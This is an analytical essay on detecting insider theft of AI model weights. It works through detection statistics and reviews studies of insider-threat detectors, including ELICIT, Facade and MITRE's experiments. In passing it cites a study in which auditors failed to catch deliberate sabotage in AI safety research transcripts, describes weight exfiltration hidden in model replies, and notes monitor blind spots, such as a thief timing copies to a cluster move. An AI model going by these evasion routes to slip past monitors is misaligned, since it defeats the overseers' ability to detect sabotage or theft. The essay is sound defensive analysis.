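Real evidence about research sessions may be far weaker than that. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors read records of research assignments, some of which contained deliberate sabotage. They rated sabotage at least 50% likely in 30 of the 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of the 49 honest ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.6. By the paper's calculation, if 1% of assignments were sabotaged, 1.6% of the auditors' flags would be right. Changing the threshold didn't help much. At 30%, the auditors flagged 45 sabotaged and 36 honest assignments, and at 70% they flagged 12 and 10. Sabotage leaves different traces from theft, so the ratio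 won't carry over exactly, but few published measurements come closer to judging a researcher's session record.

Combining several signals can make flags much more reliable. Suppose a lab watches for three things: a copy to a storage area the researcher has never used, an unusually large volume of data, and a bulk deletion soon afterwards. Each appears in half of thefts and 1% of innocent sessions, so each has a likelihood ratio of 50. If the signals are independent, their ratios multiply to 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000. When all three appear, the odds of theft rise from 1:100,000 to 1.25:1, so theft is slightly more likely than not.

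Innocent work can also set off all three signals at once. When a project moves to a new cluster, everyone on it copies large files to unfamiliar storage and then deletes the originals. Suppose one innocent session in 200 belongs to such a move. All three signals then appear together in at least 0.5% of innocent sessions, rather than the one in a million expected if they were independent. They appear together in 12.5% of thefts, so the combined likelihood ratio is at most 12.5% divided by 0.5%, or 25, which is lower than the ratio for one signal alone.

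A lab that tested the signals separately wouldn't notice the problem, because each signal can still appear in exactly 1% of innocent sessions and have its ratio of 50. The problem shows up only in how often the signals coincide, which is hard to measure because they rarely do so outside a cluster move. Even if only 50 sessions a year belonged to cluster moves, the combined ratio would be about 1,240, a hundredth of the original, and theft would account for about one in 80 sessions with all three signals.

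The best remedy is to give the detector a list of approved moves, the common cause of the three signals. It can then discount the signals for projects on the list, and the signals become strong evidence again everywhere else. With this list in place, a thief's best plan is to wait for a move and copy the model along with everyone else.

Requiring more signals also means missing more thefts when the signals are independent. In the example, only one theft in eight sets off all three. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes this trade-off for systems that match people against a list of suspicious attributes. False positives fall very quickly as the number of required matches rises, but beyond a certain point detection falls as well.

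Adding decoy systems to catch thieves can increase the number of false flags. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models decoys that innocent staff occasionally open by accident. In the model, an organisation that waited for three contacts before raising an alarm needed more decoys to keep catching 99% of malicious insiders. The extra decoys led to so many more accidental contacts that false detections rose overall.

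### Evidence that accumulates over weeks

A patient thief may never produce a strong signal, only slightly more weak ones than an innocent researcher would. But if 2% of an innocent researcher's weeks count as unusual, a rule that flags people at their first unusual week would flag 65% of innocent staff within a year. The lab needs a way to keep adding up evidence and check the total as often as it likes without eventually flagging everyone.

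Statisticians have a tool for this called an e-process, which works like a bet against the researcher's innocence. The score starts at 1. After each week the lab multiplies it by

1 + λ × (A − q),

where A is 1 for an unusual week and 0 for an ordinary one, q is the innocent rate of 2%, and λ is the size of the bet, which the lab must fix before the week begins. If λ is 5, an unusual week multiplies the score by 5.9 and an ordinary week multiplies it by 0.9. For an innocent researcher the average multiplier is 0.02 × 5.9 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow.

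By Ville's inequality, an innocent researcher's score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the lab keeps watching. A guilty researcher's score can reach 200 fairly quickly, since three unusual weeks in a row are enough, as are four out of 21.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, use this rule to monitor servers that answer users' requests, where a thief might hide weights in a model's replies. Reading researchers' records is a different problem, but the rule doesn't depend on where the events come from. They set the alarm at 200 and allow another 0.5% for the chance that they have underestimated the innocent rate, so the total risk of any false alarm is at most 1%. They also run seven scores at once, for events of different severity, and average them, so they don't have to choose in advance between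 common, weak signals and rare, strong ones.

The 1% limit applies to one stream of events, so a lab that kept a separate score for each of 1,000 researchers could expect up to ten false alarms. To keep the risk at 1% for the whole lab, it could raise the threshold from 200 to 200,000 and tighten the calibration by the same factor, but it would then take much longer to catch anyone. The lab also can't calculate precision from this limit without knowing the base rate. If it had one thief, for example, it might get one real alarm and ten false ones.

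Calibration is a bigger problem. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues measured the innocent rates on 125 replies from a server they knew was clean. Their guarantee holds only if the model, hardware, software and mix of requests stay the same, and research sessions may not meet these conditions.

A lab can't be sure that any period of a researcher's work was innocent. If she was already taking four layers a night when the lab measured her normal rate, that rate would include the thefts.

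The samples are also small. Even if none of 125 sessions were unusual, the true rate of unusual sessions could be as high as 4%, by the kind of cautious estimate these researchers use. To show that an event occurs in fewer than one innocent session in 1,000, the lab would need about 5,300 innocent sessions without it, which is more than ten years of one person's work. The lab could pool colleagues' sessions, but an interpretability researcher's ordinary week is very different from that of someone who maintains the training code.

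Finally, the rule assumes that an innocent researcher's next week has at most a 2% chance of being unusual, whatever happened in the weeks before. But research comes in bursts, and a fault that takes three weeks to find could produce three unusual weeks in a row, which is enough to set off the alarm. A cluster move could set off alarms across a whole team. Recalibrating after every such change would mean collecting a new set of trusted sessions. The rule should work better for narrow events that hardly vary between projects, such as attempts to send data from the cluster to an address outside the company.

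### Checks, interviews and accusations

A detector with low precision can still be useful, depending on what the lab does with a flag. The National Research Council gives the standard rule from decision theory, which is that the evidence needed depends on the base rate and on how much harm each of the two possible mistakes would do. A response is worthwhile when the odds of theft are higher than the harm it would do to an innocent person and their employer, divided by its benefit if the person is guilty.

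Some invented figures show how much the answer varies. Suppose stopping a theft saves the lab $50 million, and either a quiet check or an interview could lead the lab to stop one. The check takes an analyst a few hours. The interview also reduces trust and distracts a valuable researcher. An accusation could end an innocent person's career and adds little protection, because the lab could already have suspended their access by then.

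| Response | Cost if innocent | Gain if guilty | Odds needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Quiet check | $1,000 | $50 million | 1 to 50,000 | 2 |
| Interview | $100,000 | $50 million | 1 to 500 | 200 |
| Accusation | $9 million | $1 million | 9 to 1 | 900,000 |

The last column assumes starting odds of 1 to 100,000. The original flag, with its ratio of 90, easily justifies a quiet check but not an interview. Following up all 5,000 flags would cost $5 million a year and require checking about 20 sessions every working day.

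The checks would have to be good, though. An analyst might look for an evaluation job that read the copy, or for a fault report that explains why the copy was made. If these checks cleared 98% of the innocent sessions and only 10% of the thefts, about 100 innocent sessions and four thefts would remain. The odds of theft would be 1 to 25, high enough for an interview but far too low for an accusation. An accusation would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 200.

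Doctors often start with cheap, harmless tests and save the expensive or invasive ones for people who test positive. Anthropic filters the flags on its AI agents similarly. The National Research Council points out that the error rates of successive tests multiply only if the tests are independent. An analyst who looks at the same log entries that set off the detector tends to repeat its mistakes. The Council also found that polygraph screening had no accurate follow-up test, and advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against an employee.

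Even a full investigation may not settle the matter. The IRS cases took 464 days on average, according to the GAO. Investigators confirmed 27% of them and found no proof in 50%, though the GAO notes that this doesn't mean those employees were innocent. The rest remained unresolved because the employee left first.

The lab also has to decide when to act. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats this as a choice of how long to wait after a signal, since acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The paper derives the best waiting time and a simpler rule for organisations that would find the optimal one too hard to apply. In simulations, the simpler rule did better than common alternatives, including "m-strike" policies, in which an organisation acts after a fixed number of signals.

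Waiting works if the lab can still prevent most of the damage later. The researcher's 21:05 copy was still in the company's cloud, so an analyst could have waited until morning to see whether an evaluation job read it. A transfer out of the company leaves much less time. At one gigabit per second, 140 gigabytes takes about 19 minutes to send, and the lab can't get the weights back afterwards. It would be sensible to pause such a transfer automatically and investigate afterwards, because a pause does little more than delay an innocent researcher.

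## Detectors tested on the activity of real staff

Those calculations used invented error rates. To measure real ones, researchers have run detectors on records of people at work, usually with a few staged thefts mixed in. Nobody designed these detectors for model checkpoints, but one monitored a source-code repository, several analyzed typed commands, and one was tested on detecting volunteers who were searching for AI research, including model weights.

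Almost all of them depend on a behavioural baseline. Building one takes several steps, and the researcher's evening causes trouble at most of them.

### From log entries to a score

A single command can produce hundreds of log entries. Loading the checkpoint from step 40,500 may open dozens of files, so a detector that counted file reads would register a burst of activity when the researcher had typed only one line. The detector therefore first has to group events into actions. *elicit* (Maloof and Stephens, 2007) describes a system of that name for finding insiders who gather information unrelated to their jobs. ELICIT starts a new group whenever the server or network protocol changes, or when more than ten seconds pass between events. It treats a group of more than 20 events as one action if they arrive faster than two a second. Those limits suited an office network, but on a cluster, one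 14-gigabyte piece of a checkpoint can take longer than ten seconds to write, so the same rules could split the 20:25 conversion into many separate actions.

The lab then has to work out who performed each action. In ELICIT's data, 83% of events initially had no user's name. The software inferred the missing names from who had used the same computer shortly before and afterwards. Its answers matched those of two network engineers on 99 of 100 test events, and it could assign a user to 65% of the unnamed events. Of those it couldn't assign, 82% came from 25 machines running automated processes, and the rest came from machines that several people used at once. A training cluster has both problems, since many people share its machines and AI agents run commands under staff accounts. An error there could put one person's copying in another person's record.

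The next step is to choose features, the properties of an action that a detector will measure. ELICIT had 76 detectors, each built around a hypothesis about what a thief might do. One measured how many floors lay between someone's office and the printer they used, on the theory that a thief would not want close colleagues to see the pages. This was a reasonable feature because staff rarely printed on other floors. Over six weeks, they sent 32,475 of 34,279 documents to a printer on their own floor. For the researcher, a lab might measure the gigabytes she writes, the hours she works, how much she deletes, and whether she has used a storage area before. Using a new storage area resembles using a distant printer, but ByteDance's figures suggest that moving checkpoints is far more common than printing on another floor.

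A detector also needs a threshold for excessive activity. Maloof and Stephens found that the number of documents people opened in 15 minutes followed a folded normal distribution, which in its simplest form is the right-hand half of a bell curve. Their software fitted this distribution to a person's past activity and raised an alert when the latest count was very improbable under it. For print jobs, their experts set the limit at a probability of 0.015.

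Suppose the amount the researcher writes in 15 minutes fits such a curve, and the underlying bell curve has a standard deviation of 20 gigabytes. The 0.015 limit then falls at about 49 gigabytes. Her 140-gigabyte conversion is seven standard deviations out, with a probability under the curve of less than one in a hundred billion. Yet someone in her job might convert a checkpoint every month. Researchers occasionally write very large amounts of data in a burst, so under a curve fitted to ordinary hours, a routine conversion looks practically impossible. ELICIT also had a version that followed the shape of the past data instead of assuming one. That version would suit a lab better, but it would need a history long enough to include several conversions.

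### New hires, new projects and deadlines

Comparing people with their colleagues helps when their own history doesn't show what is normal for their current work. A new hire has no history, and someone who changes projects has a long history, but of different work. In the week before a deadline, a whole team may work at hours and volumes that none of them has reached before.

Google has done this since 2018 with a system called Facade. As Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Facade*, explain, it describes an employee mainly through other people: those who attend the same meetings, review the same code, or share a manager or budget. It describes a document or database by who has opened it before. The model learns to give a high suspicion score when these two groups of people don't match. In theory, this is equivalent to ranking events by a ratio known as lift,

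lift = P(action given the person's context) / P(action),

with the lowest values the most suspicious. Suppose one file access in 10,000 across the lab involves this training run's checkpoints, but one in 50 does among people with the researcher's colleagues and role. The lift is 200, so her loading a checkpoint at 19:12 looks unsurprising even though few people at the lab ever do it.

Facade can score new hires immediately because they have a manager and meetings from their first day. It also refreshes everyone's context daily, so a change of project should register about as fast as the person's calendar changes. But a researcher who helps another team for an evening, before anyone updates a reporting line or schedules a meeting, would still look out of place.

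To handle deadlines, Facade has a filter that removes an event if several people with similar colleagues did something similar at about the same time. In tests, this cut the false-positive rate for requests to internal websites and services by a factor of more than 20 at the strictest settings. The filter could also remove most of the false flags caused by a cluster move, without anyone maintaining a list of approved moves. It would do little to prevent false flags on the researcher, who was investigating the fault alone.

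ELICIT's final step uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to combine the alerts. A single yes-or-no variable at the top represents whether the user is a malicious insider. The 76 activities below it are each linked to the detector that looks for that activity. Three experts who had worked on real insider cases estimated how likely malicious and innocent users were to do each activity. The software then applies Bayes' rule to the pattern of alerts and gives each user a threat score between 0 and 1.

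This layout treats an innocent person's odd activities as independent, so it has the same weakness as multiplying likelihood ratios. A single training fault could explain why the researcher worked late, wrote far more data than usual, used a different storage area and deleted files in bulk, but the network would count these as four separate pieces of evidence against her.

### What ELICIT caught and missed

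Maloof, at Georgetown University, and Stephens, at the US research organisation MITRE, studied 284 days of traffic from a working corporate network. They turned 16 terabytes of raw data into more than 91 million events from over 3,900 users. Sensors placed between staff computers and internal servers recorded searches, downloads and printing. They did not record what people did on their own machines or, for privacy reasons, any traffic to or from the internet.

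The data contained no known thefts, so a red team supplied some. Its members used their own accounts and received a topic to steal information about, but no instructions on how to do it. An intermediary inserted their activity into the real traffic and told the developers only which month to search. Of eight attempts, two dropped out because a wrong setting had sent the traffic around the sensors. These are the other six:

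| What the red-team member took | Days active | Days flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Technical information on aviation | 4 | 4 |
| Financial information (first person) | 1 | 1 |
| Financial information (second person) | 3 | 2 |
| A wide range of sensitive documents, before leaving the company | 4 | 4 |
| Documents on knowledge management | 5 | 5 |
| Software from an internal repository | 2 | 0 |

ELICIT flagged 16 of the 19 days, or 84%. On an average working day it also flagged 23 of the 1,548 people who were active, a false-positive rate of 1.5%.

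The system completely missed the scenario that most resembles weight theft, in which a person took software from a repository. That person had threat scores of 0.071 and 0.037 on the two days, ranking 149th and 238th. The sensors had captured the activity, but the developers had designed their detectors around documents and had none for the repository server. A lab that bought a detector built for offices could easily have the same gap around its checkpoint storage, and good results on stolen documents would not reveal it.

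The other missed day was the second person's first look at a financial system, which produced 135 events and set off only two detectors. On the following days, this person was more active, in more varied ways, and set off 22 and 20 detectors. ELICIT therefore seems to work best when a thief has to search widely. Someone who already knows where the checkpoint is can take it with a few commands, so their record would look more like the first day than the later ones.

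Administrative staff made up 10% of users but caused 39% of false alarms, so they were nearly six times as likely as other users to cause one. Their jobs involved a lot of activity across many departments, which the detectors were designed to flag. Their equivalents in a lab would probably be the engineers who run evaluations, manage storage and restart failed jobs at night. These engineers open other teams' checkpoints, move them between systems and delete old copies. If reviewers got used to dismissing flags on them, or raised the threshold for them, the lab would be monitoring some of the people with the widest access least closely.

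If the company had one real insider, active on five of the year's 250 working days, ELICIT would raise about four true flags and 5,750 false ones at the measured rates, so roughly one flag in 1,400 would be correct.

The ranking is much more useful than that figure suggests. On 15 of the 19 days, the red-team member had the highest or second-highest score in the company. An analyst who reviewed only the top two people each day would do 500 reviews a year and catch the insider on about four of the five days. About one review in 130 would concern the real insider. This is a reason for a lab to fix the number of reviews per day instead of the score that triggers a review.

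But the test thefts were easier to detect than real ones in two ways. The red team kept its thefts separate from its ordinary work so that the intermediary could remove them cleanly. Most of the scenarios also involved information unrelated to the person's job, which is what ELICIT's detectors for unusual searches responded to, whereas the researcher has a good reason to open her checkpoint.

### Source code, Google staff and one real insider

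Source code resembles model weights more closely, because staff need broad access to it and use it in unpredictable ways. In 2014, Gates, Li and colleagues, in *Detecting Insider Information Theft Using Features from File Access Logs*, studied a year of logs from a commercial code repository with about 2,000 users and 512,000 files. Their idea was that a file is less suspicious if it sits close to files that the person has opened before. One of their measures was

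score = levels up to the nearest shared folder / levels up to the root,

where the root is the top folder of the whole repository. Suppose the researcher has often worked in the folder /runs/m70/checkpoints/step40000 and now opens a file in /runs/m70/checkpoints/step40500. The new file is two levels below the shared folder and five below the root, so it scores 0.4. A file in a completely different branch would score 1. The version that Gates and colleagues used in most of their tests takes logarithms of both lengths, so that files near the root don't score too harshly.

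The researchers simulated theft by adding all the files from randomly chosen folders to a user's record. Their best method combined the number of files that were new to the user with how far the user's activity had shifted relative to everyone else's. For thefts of 1,000 to 2,500 files, it caught about 80% at a false-positive rate of 2.5%. Counting new files alone had a false-positive rate of nearly 5% at the same detection rate. With 2,000 users, the better method would still flag about 50 innocent people in each test period of roughly a month.

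Honest users opened unfamiliar files very often. In the test period, the average user opened about 600 different files, about 300 of them new to that user. Gates and colleagues mention debugging as one reason, since an employee may have to look into other components to find the cause of a fault.

The method would probably work less well for detecting weight theft. The smallest simulated theft involved 500 files, while a converted model may have only a few dozen. Randomly chosen folders are also usually far from a user's own work, whereas the step-40,500 checkpoint is right next to files the researcher opens every week.

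Facade's test at Google had the same limitation by design. Fifteen employees spent two weeks trying to reach sensitive information outside their normal work, while the rest of the company worked as usual. They could choose from four kinds of target, including AI research, which covered unpublished papers, source code and model weights. Company policy forbade them to take any data out, so the test measured how well Facade detects people looking for secrets, not how well it detects copying.

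If analysts had audited the ten highest-ranked people each day, skipping anyone they had audited in the past week, they would have found three or four of the fifteen attackers. That is impressive in a workforce of more than 100,000. But if a company of that size had one such attacker a year, it would carry out 3,650 audits and have slightly less than a one-in-four chance of finding that attacker.

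Kantchelian and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 0.0003% for single events, but this applies only to the highest-ranked of the 980 attack events. To find at least one attack event for three of the four kinds of target, analysts would have to audit one event in 10,000, or thousands a day.

A thief may already have been active when the lab measured what was normal. Kantchelian and colleagues tested a similar case by adding attack events to Facade's training data and labelling them as ordinary work. Even with four copies of each attack in the data, Facade could still find some of the attacks while auditing one event in 100,000. With 256 copies, it did worse than chance. A few past thefts therefore probably wouldn't ruin a company-wide baseline, but a long-running theft might.

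Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade can't detect misuse that looks the same as someone's everyday work. They call it unsuitable for catching an employee who opens sensitive files relevant to their own job, and say that Google relies on other defences for that. Two other limitations apply to the researcher's session. Facade ignores the first access to any file because there are no earlier users to compare her with, and the file she converted at 20:25 was new. Kantchelian and colleagues also say that how to represent terminal commands is an open question, and she did most of her work in a terminal.

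All these tests used staged thefts, but in *Validating an insider threat detection system*, Agrafiotis, Erola and colleagues tested their software with a multinational technology company of 16,000 staff that had already caught a real insider. The Oxford team never saw the data. The company ran the software on its own file-access logs from 2014 and sent back summary statistics and details of the alerts for the guilty employee.

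Over September and October, when the insider was active, the system raised 129,797 alerts about 4,129 people, a quarter of the workforce. It rated 42,420 of the alerts as severe, but none of those were about the insider. A security team that started with the most severe alerts would have had to review all 42,420 before reaching any about the insider.

The insider stood out by setting off all twelve types of alert in one day, 29 September. Flagged employees averaged about half an alert a day, and nobody else set off so many types in so short a time. Agrafiotis and colleagues take this as a significant indication, and it does suggest that an unusual combination can be more informative than one extreme value. However, they found the pattern by examining someone they already knew was guilty, and one case can't show whether it would identify another thief. Some of the twelve types also overlapped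 heavily, so a large batch of downloads would raise both the count for each kind of file request and the total.

The company's baseline period was only seven days. Agrafiotis and colleagues single out research and development as a department where working hours and file use change radically over time, and they propose a rolling baseline of a person's last thirty days. With that baseline, the first days of each new investigation by the researcher would look abnormal, and a long investigation would gradually come to look normal.

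### Typed commands

The data closest to a terminal record come from a much older study, *Computer Intrusion* (Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues, 2001), which collected 15,000 commands from each of about 70 Unix users. The researchers chose 50 users as victims and inserted blocks of 100 commands from the other 20 into the victims' records, as if a colleague had used an unlocked computer. They trained each detector on a victim's first 5,000 commands, then tested whether it could find the inserted blocks.

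The simplest method, called uniqueness, looked for commands that the user had never typed before and that few other people used. There were many rare commands to find, since almost half of the different commands in the training data came from only one person. Other methods looked at the order of commands. One impostor repeatedly typed three commands that the victim also used, but in a sequence the victim had never typed. The methods based on order responded to this sequence, but uniqueness did not.

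Ben Salem and Stolfo, in *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search-Behavior Modeling Approach*, list these results alongside later attempts on the same data. Some of them are:

| Method | Impostor blocks detected | Innocent blocks flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uniqueness (2001) | 39.4% | 1.4% |
| Order of commands, one step at a time (2001) | 69.3% | 6.7% |
| Semi-global alignment (later) | 75.8% | 7.7% |
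| Naïve Bayes with EM (later) | 75.0% | 1.3% |

Schonlau and colleagues asked the designers of four methods to aim for a false alarm rate of 1%, and none achieved it. Even at 1.3%, a researcher who typed 200 commands a day would produce 500 blocks a year and trigger six or seven false alarms.

For privacy reasons, the records left out arguments, the parts of a command that name files and set options. Without them, a record of the researcher's evening might show little more than "python", "cp" and "rm", and nobody could tell from it whether she had copied a model or a chart. A lab's own records would normally include arguments, which should make such cases easier to tell apart. But like Schonlau's data, they would also include commands that scripts had run.

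More fundamentally, the study was about detecting whether someone other than the account's owner was at the keyboard. The researcher is the owner, so even a perfect detector of impostors would not flag her, whether she was debugging or stealing. Such a detector would help if someone else had taken over her account, which is a real but different threat to weights.

Ben Salem and Stolfo grouped commands into categories such as gathering information, changing permissions and copying, so that a detector could recognise an unfamiliar command by its purpose. This slightly improved the results on Schonlau's data. They then collected new data from Windows users and modelled only how people search for files. This detector caught every impostor, with a false-positive rate of 1.4%. It worked because someone using a stranger's computer has to search for files, but an insider who takes a checkpoint from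 her own project does not need to search for it.

A lab's detector could still use the categories to treat a Python script that writes weights, a storage command and an ordinary copy as the same kind of action. A new tool would then be less likely to cause errors, but the lab would still have to explain why each copy was made.

### Simulated staff and language models

Few researchers can get records like these, so most test their detectors on simulated employees. The usual choice is the CERT dataset from Carnegie Mellon University, which contains logins, emails, web visits and file activity from an imaginary company. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2013 paper by Glasser and Lindauer, who helped create the dataset, describes its limits. They had no comparable real data, so their choices of how often employees did things were "largely ad hoc". The simulated data was also much cleaner than the real records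 the research programme later worked with.

In their example, simulated data can confirm that a detector finds the 0.1% of employees who use USB drives most, but it can't show that those employees are more likely to be thieves, because the scriptwriters decided how the simulated thieves behave. In one script, an employee grows unhappy after layoffs, becomes less punctual and uploads documents to Dropbox. Catching this employee shows that a detector can recognize the scripted behavior, but not that it would catch a real thief.

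Kantchelian and colleagues argue that CERT's simulated staff are far more predictable than real ones, so detectors tested on them will raise fewer false alarms than they would at a large company. According to *OrgForge-IT*, CERT also doesn't include staging on a user's machine, which is one of the events that matter most here.

Studies of detectors based on language models have mostly used the same data. *Insight-LLM* (2025) uses two versions of it. In the smaller one, 70 of the 1,000 employees are malicious over 18 months. At that base rate, if a detector caught 90% of thieves and flagged 1% of innocent employees, 87% of the employees it flagged would be thieves. If there were one thief per 1,000 employees, that share would fall to 8%.

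The base rate again depends on the unit being judged. Insight-LLM judges individual activities, and only about one in 4,500 is malicious. A reader who sees a high score on CERT needs to know which of these base rates it was measured at. Other researchers choose their own base rates. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) has language models search simulated logs in which 1% of the messages come from insiders.

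The employees in the CERT dataset are simulated and the incidents are scripted, as *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) notes. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) is therefore wrong to call CERT "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset" and to treat its results on CERT as evidence that its detector works outside a simulation.

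Existing detectors score lower even on a richer simulation than CERT. *Dataset and Source Code*, the project page for the newer simulated dataset ChimeraLog, reports that their average F1 score was 0.99 on CERT and 0.83 on ChimeraLog. F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number with a maximum of 1.

Some language-model detectors run on real company logs. *RedChronos* (2025) describes one at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu that cut the log samples security staff had to analyse by about 90%. That figure measures work saved rather than the share of threats detected, since discarding 90% of the samples at random would save just as much work. *ADR* (2026), a paper on a deployed monitor for AI agents, found that 49% of the alerts sent to analysts were false, largely because of complicated but harmless sessions such as work on large codebases.

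*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested a language model as a filter for alerts in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. The simulation included 26 types of attack, and one of the thefts of weights or user data was a personal job that loads the production checkpoint. The model removed 90% of the false alerts but also 31% to 44% of the attacks, so an attack was about six times as likely as a false alarm to survive the review. That likelihood ratio is useful for a second check, but a lab that relied on the filter would lose about a third or more of the thefts its first detector had found.

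Canale's complete system, which limits what the language model may dismiss, flagged 61% of attacks at 5.8 false positives a day. It found 17% of attacks of types that Canale hadn't used to tune it. ELICIT's blind spot for the software repository was a similar failure. A lab has more reason than most organizations to worry about such failures because it has so few known weight thefts to tune a detector on.

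Even the 17% was measured under favourable conditions. Every system in the simulated company keeps logs, the records are easy to link, and the staff are far more alike than the people in the reference data. Canale also tested the detectors on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included activity by a red team. The detectors found red-team activity only once when limited to ten false positives a day. Those records came from a single kind of log and had no tables linking accounts to people and devices, so a well-instrumented lab should do better. A lab whose terminal history, storage logs and network logs don't share a common user name may do about as badly.

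## Experiments with the same task and different intent

The red teams that tested ELICIT and Facade behaved differently from their colleagues because they were looking for information outside their own jobs. A detector could catch them by recognising that behaviour, but an honest employee suddenly assigned the same unfamiliar topic might have scored just as high. To find out whether a record can reveal purpose, researchers need to compare honest and dishonest people doing the same task.

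Likelihood ratios show what this comparison adds. Suppose a session contains a suspicious task, such as copying a whole converted checkpoint, and also some further signal. The combined likelihood ratio is

[P(task | theft) / P(task | innocent)] × [P(signal | task, theft) / P(signal | task, innocent)].

Tests like ELICIT's can produce good results from the left-hand ratio alone. If every theft involves such a copy and only one innocent session in 200 does, that ratio is 200, which raises the odds of theft from 1:100,000 to 1:500. To make theft as likely as not, the right-hand ratio would have to be 500, and that can come only from differences between people who made the same copy for different reasons.

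MITRE, which built ELICIT, has run three experiments on how behaviour differs when people do the same task with different intent. MITRE's *Our Approach* explains that studying convicted thieves can't replace these experiments because it provides no baseline. Employees who send data to a competitor behave much like employees who send material to a client, so a company that looks for the thieves' behaviour gets many false positives.

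### A week on a monitored laptop

*Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness* (Caputo, Stephens and colleagues, 2009) describes the first experiment, which randomly assigned 61 MITRE employees to a benign or a malicious role. All of them had to gather information from the company's intranet and the internet. In both scenarios, the participant had fallen on hard times. In the malicious scenario, the participant could get a better-paid job by bringing inside information about a sensitive contract. In the benign one, the participant was researching a topic for a high-profile team and would earn a promotion and a raise for exceptional work. The topic was biosecurity for both groups, according to *Cyber Security and Insider Threat*, a set of workshop slides (Caputo, 2009).

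Participants had 10 hours, spread over seven days, on a laptop that recorded what they did on the machine and over the network. At the end they handed in the laptop and a CD of their findings.

The researchers told participants that they were testing software against keystroke loggers. This got their consent to monitoring without revealing why the researchers wanted it. Caputo and colleagues considered the deception necessary because they could ask people to act maliciously, but couldn't tell a control group not to without revealing the study's purpose. The person who supervised the sessions didn't know the hypotheses either. After debriefing everyone, the team dropped a few participants who had worked out the purpose and a few who hadn't done the task properly. Caputo lists 25 benign and 26 malicious participants, ten fewer than were recruited.

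The malicious participants tended to run more searches, download as many documents on the topic as they could find, and hand most of them over whole. The benign participants gathered less material and spent time organising and condensing it. On average, malicious participants delivered 375 megabytes and benign ones 69.

The malicious group also spread the work over more logins and more often reached information indirectly, which Caputo and colleagues interpreted as attempts to avoid the monitoring. The benign group showed no significant signs of evasion.

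Error rates depend on how much the two groups overlapped, which can't be determined from the more than fivefold difference between their averages. The paper doesn't give the spread, but the capacity of the CD allows a rough estimate. An ordinary CD holds about 700 megabytes, so a few enormous deliveries can't explain the malicious average, and about half of that group or more must have exceeded the benign average of 69 megabytes. However, four of the 25 benign participants could also have delivered 375 megabytes each without pushing their group's average above 69. An alarm set at 375 megabytes might therefore have flagged none of the benign participants or as many as 16% of them. Even if it had flagged none, a sample of 25 could not rule out a true false-positive rate of 11% at the usual 95% confidence level. Caputo, Maloof and Stephens (2009), in *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets*,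 describe the results as preliminary.

The two groups may also have delivered different amounts because the imaginary recipients in their scenarios wanted different things. A team that commissions research wants a useful summary, while a competitor may well prefer the original documents. An honest employee assembling files for an archive or a lawsuit would also take whole documents.

### Sending the same material to a customer or a competitor

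The later experiments took place on live corporate networks. In 2018, 150 employees working on site searched for and collected sensitive internal information but did not remove it. In another study in 2021, 150 employees working remotely because of the pandemic also sent the material out.

MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) describes three groups in the 2021 experiment. Benign participants sent the information to a government customer as if this were part of their everyday job. Malicious participants had a nearly identical scenario, but the recipient was a competitor. The third group had the malicious scenario and deep expertise in attacking and defending computer systems. MITRE's *Identifying and Reverse Engineering Data-Driven Cyber Risk Indicators for Malicious Evasion* reports that 50 participants had this expertise, so about 100 were in the other two groups.

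This design largely fixes the problem with the first one, since both honest and dishonest participants had to deliver internal material to an outside organisation. It also comes closer to ordinary work. In the first experiment, participants did the assignment on a separate laptop, so the researchers never saw them mix it with their other tasks. In 2021 they recorded each participant's activity during the week of the task and the weeks before and after, collecting more than ten terabytes. They also interviewed participants about what they had done and why.

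MITRE concluded that neither anomaly detection nor data-loss-prevention software, which looks for sensitive material leaving a company, helped to find insiders. Its summary doesn't explain why, but the experiment's design suggests a reason. The assignment probably made the week unusual for everyone who took part, so a detector that compared people's behaviour with their own past behaviour could have flagged both groups. Software that recognised the sensitive files would have detected them whether they were going to the customer or the competitor.

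ELICIT and Facade succeeded in tests that included no honest people assigned the same task, so these results don't contradict theirs. Like the sessions of MITRE's benign participants, the researcher's session was unusual for an honest reason.

The expert group is probably the best match for staff at an AI lab, who know their systems well and can write their own tools. MITRE doesn't say in its summary whether the experts were harder to detect than the other malicious participants. It reports only that the experiment as a whole produced many indicators for searching and collecting, along with useful combinations of them.

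### Transfers, working hours and sequences

In 2023, MITRE received funding for three more analyses, and the results appeared in its *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024). One analysis used the interviews to catalogue how participants had removed data and avoided notice. Many of their methods broke no rules. Many of the transfers were visible in the logs but hard to distinguish from legitimate ones. MITRE therefore advises companies to concentrate on risky activity before exfiltration, because detecting the transfer alone is unlikely to be worth the cost.

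A lab should be careful with that advice. The transfers in 2021 were hard to judge partly because the benign participants also had a good reason to send internal material to another organisation. Someone debugging a checkpoint rarely needs to send weights outside the company. Labs have legitimate reasons to send weights outside, such as supplying a cloud provider that runs the model for customers, but presumably only a few teams do so, through approved systems. An unexplained transfer to an outside address would therefore be much stronger evidence in a lab than it was in the experiment. MITRE's finding applies better to the 21:05 copy between two storage areas, since honest colleagues routinely make similar copies.

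The stage before exfiltration is also less informative in a lab, because the researcher didn't have to search for her checkpoint the way MITRE's participants did for their material.

MITRE also recommends that companies ignore when people work, unless the behaviour is egregious. It gives no figures for how often either group worked late, and people working from home during a pandemic may have kept unusual hours. The advice suits a lab even better than an office, because agents and on-call engineers there work through the night.

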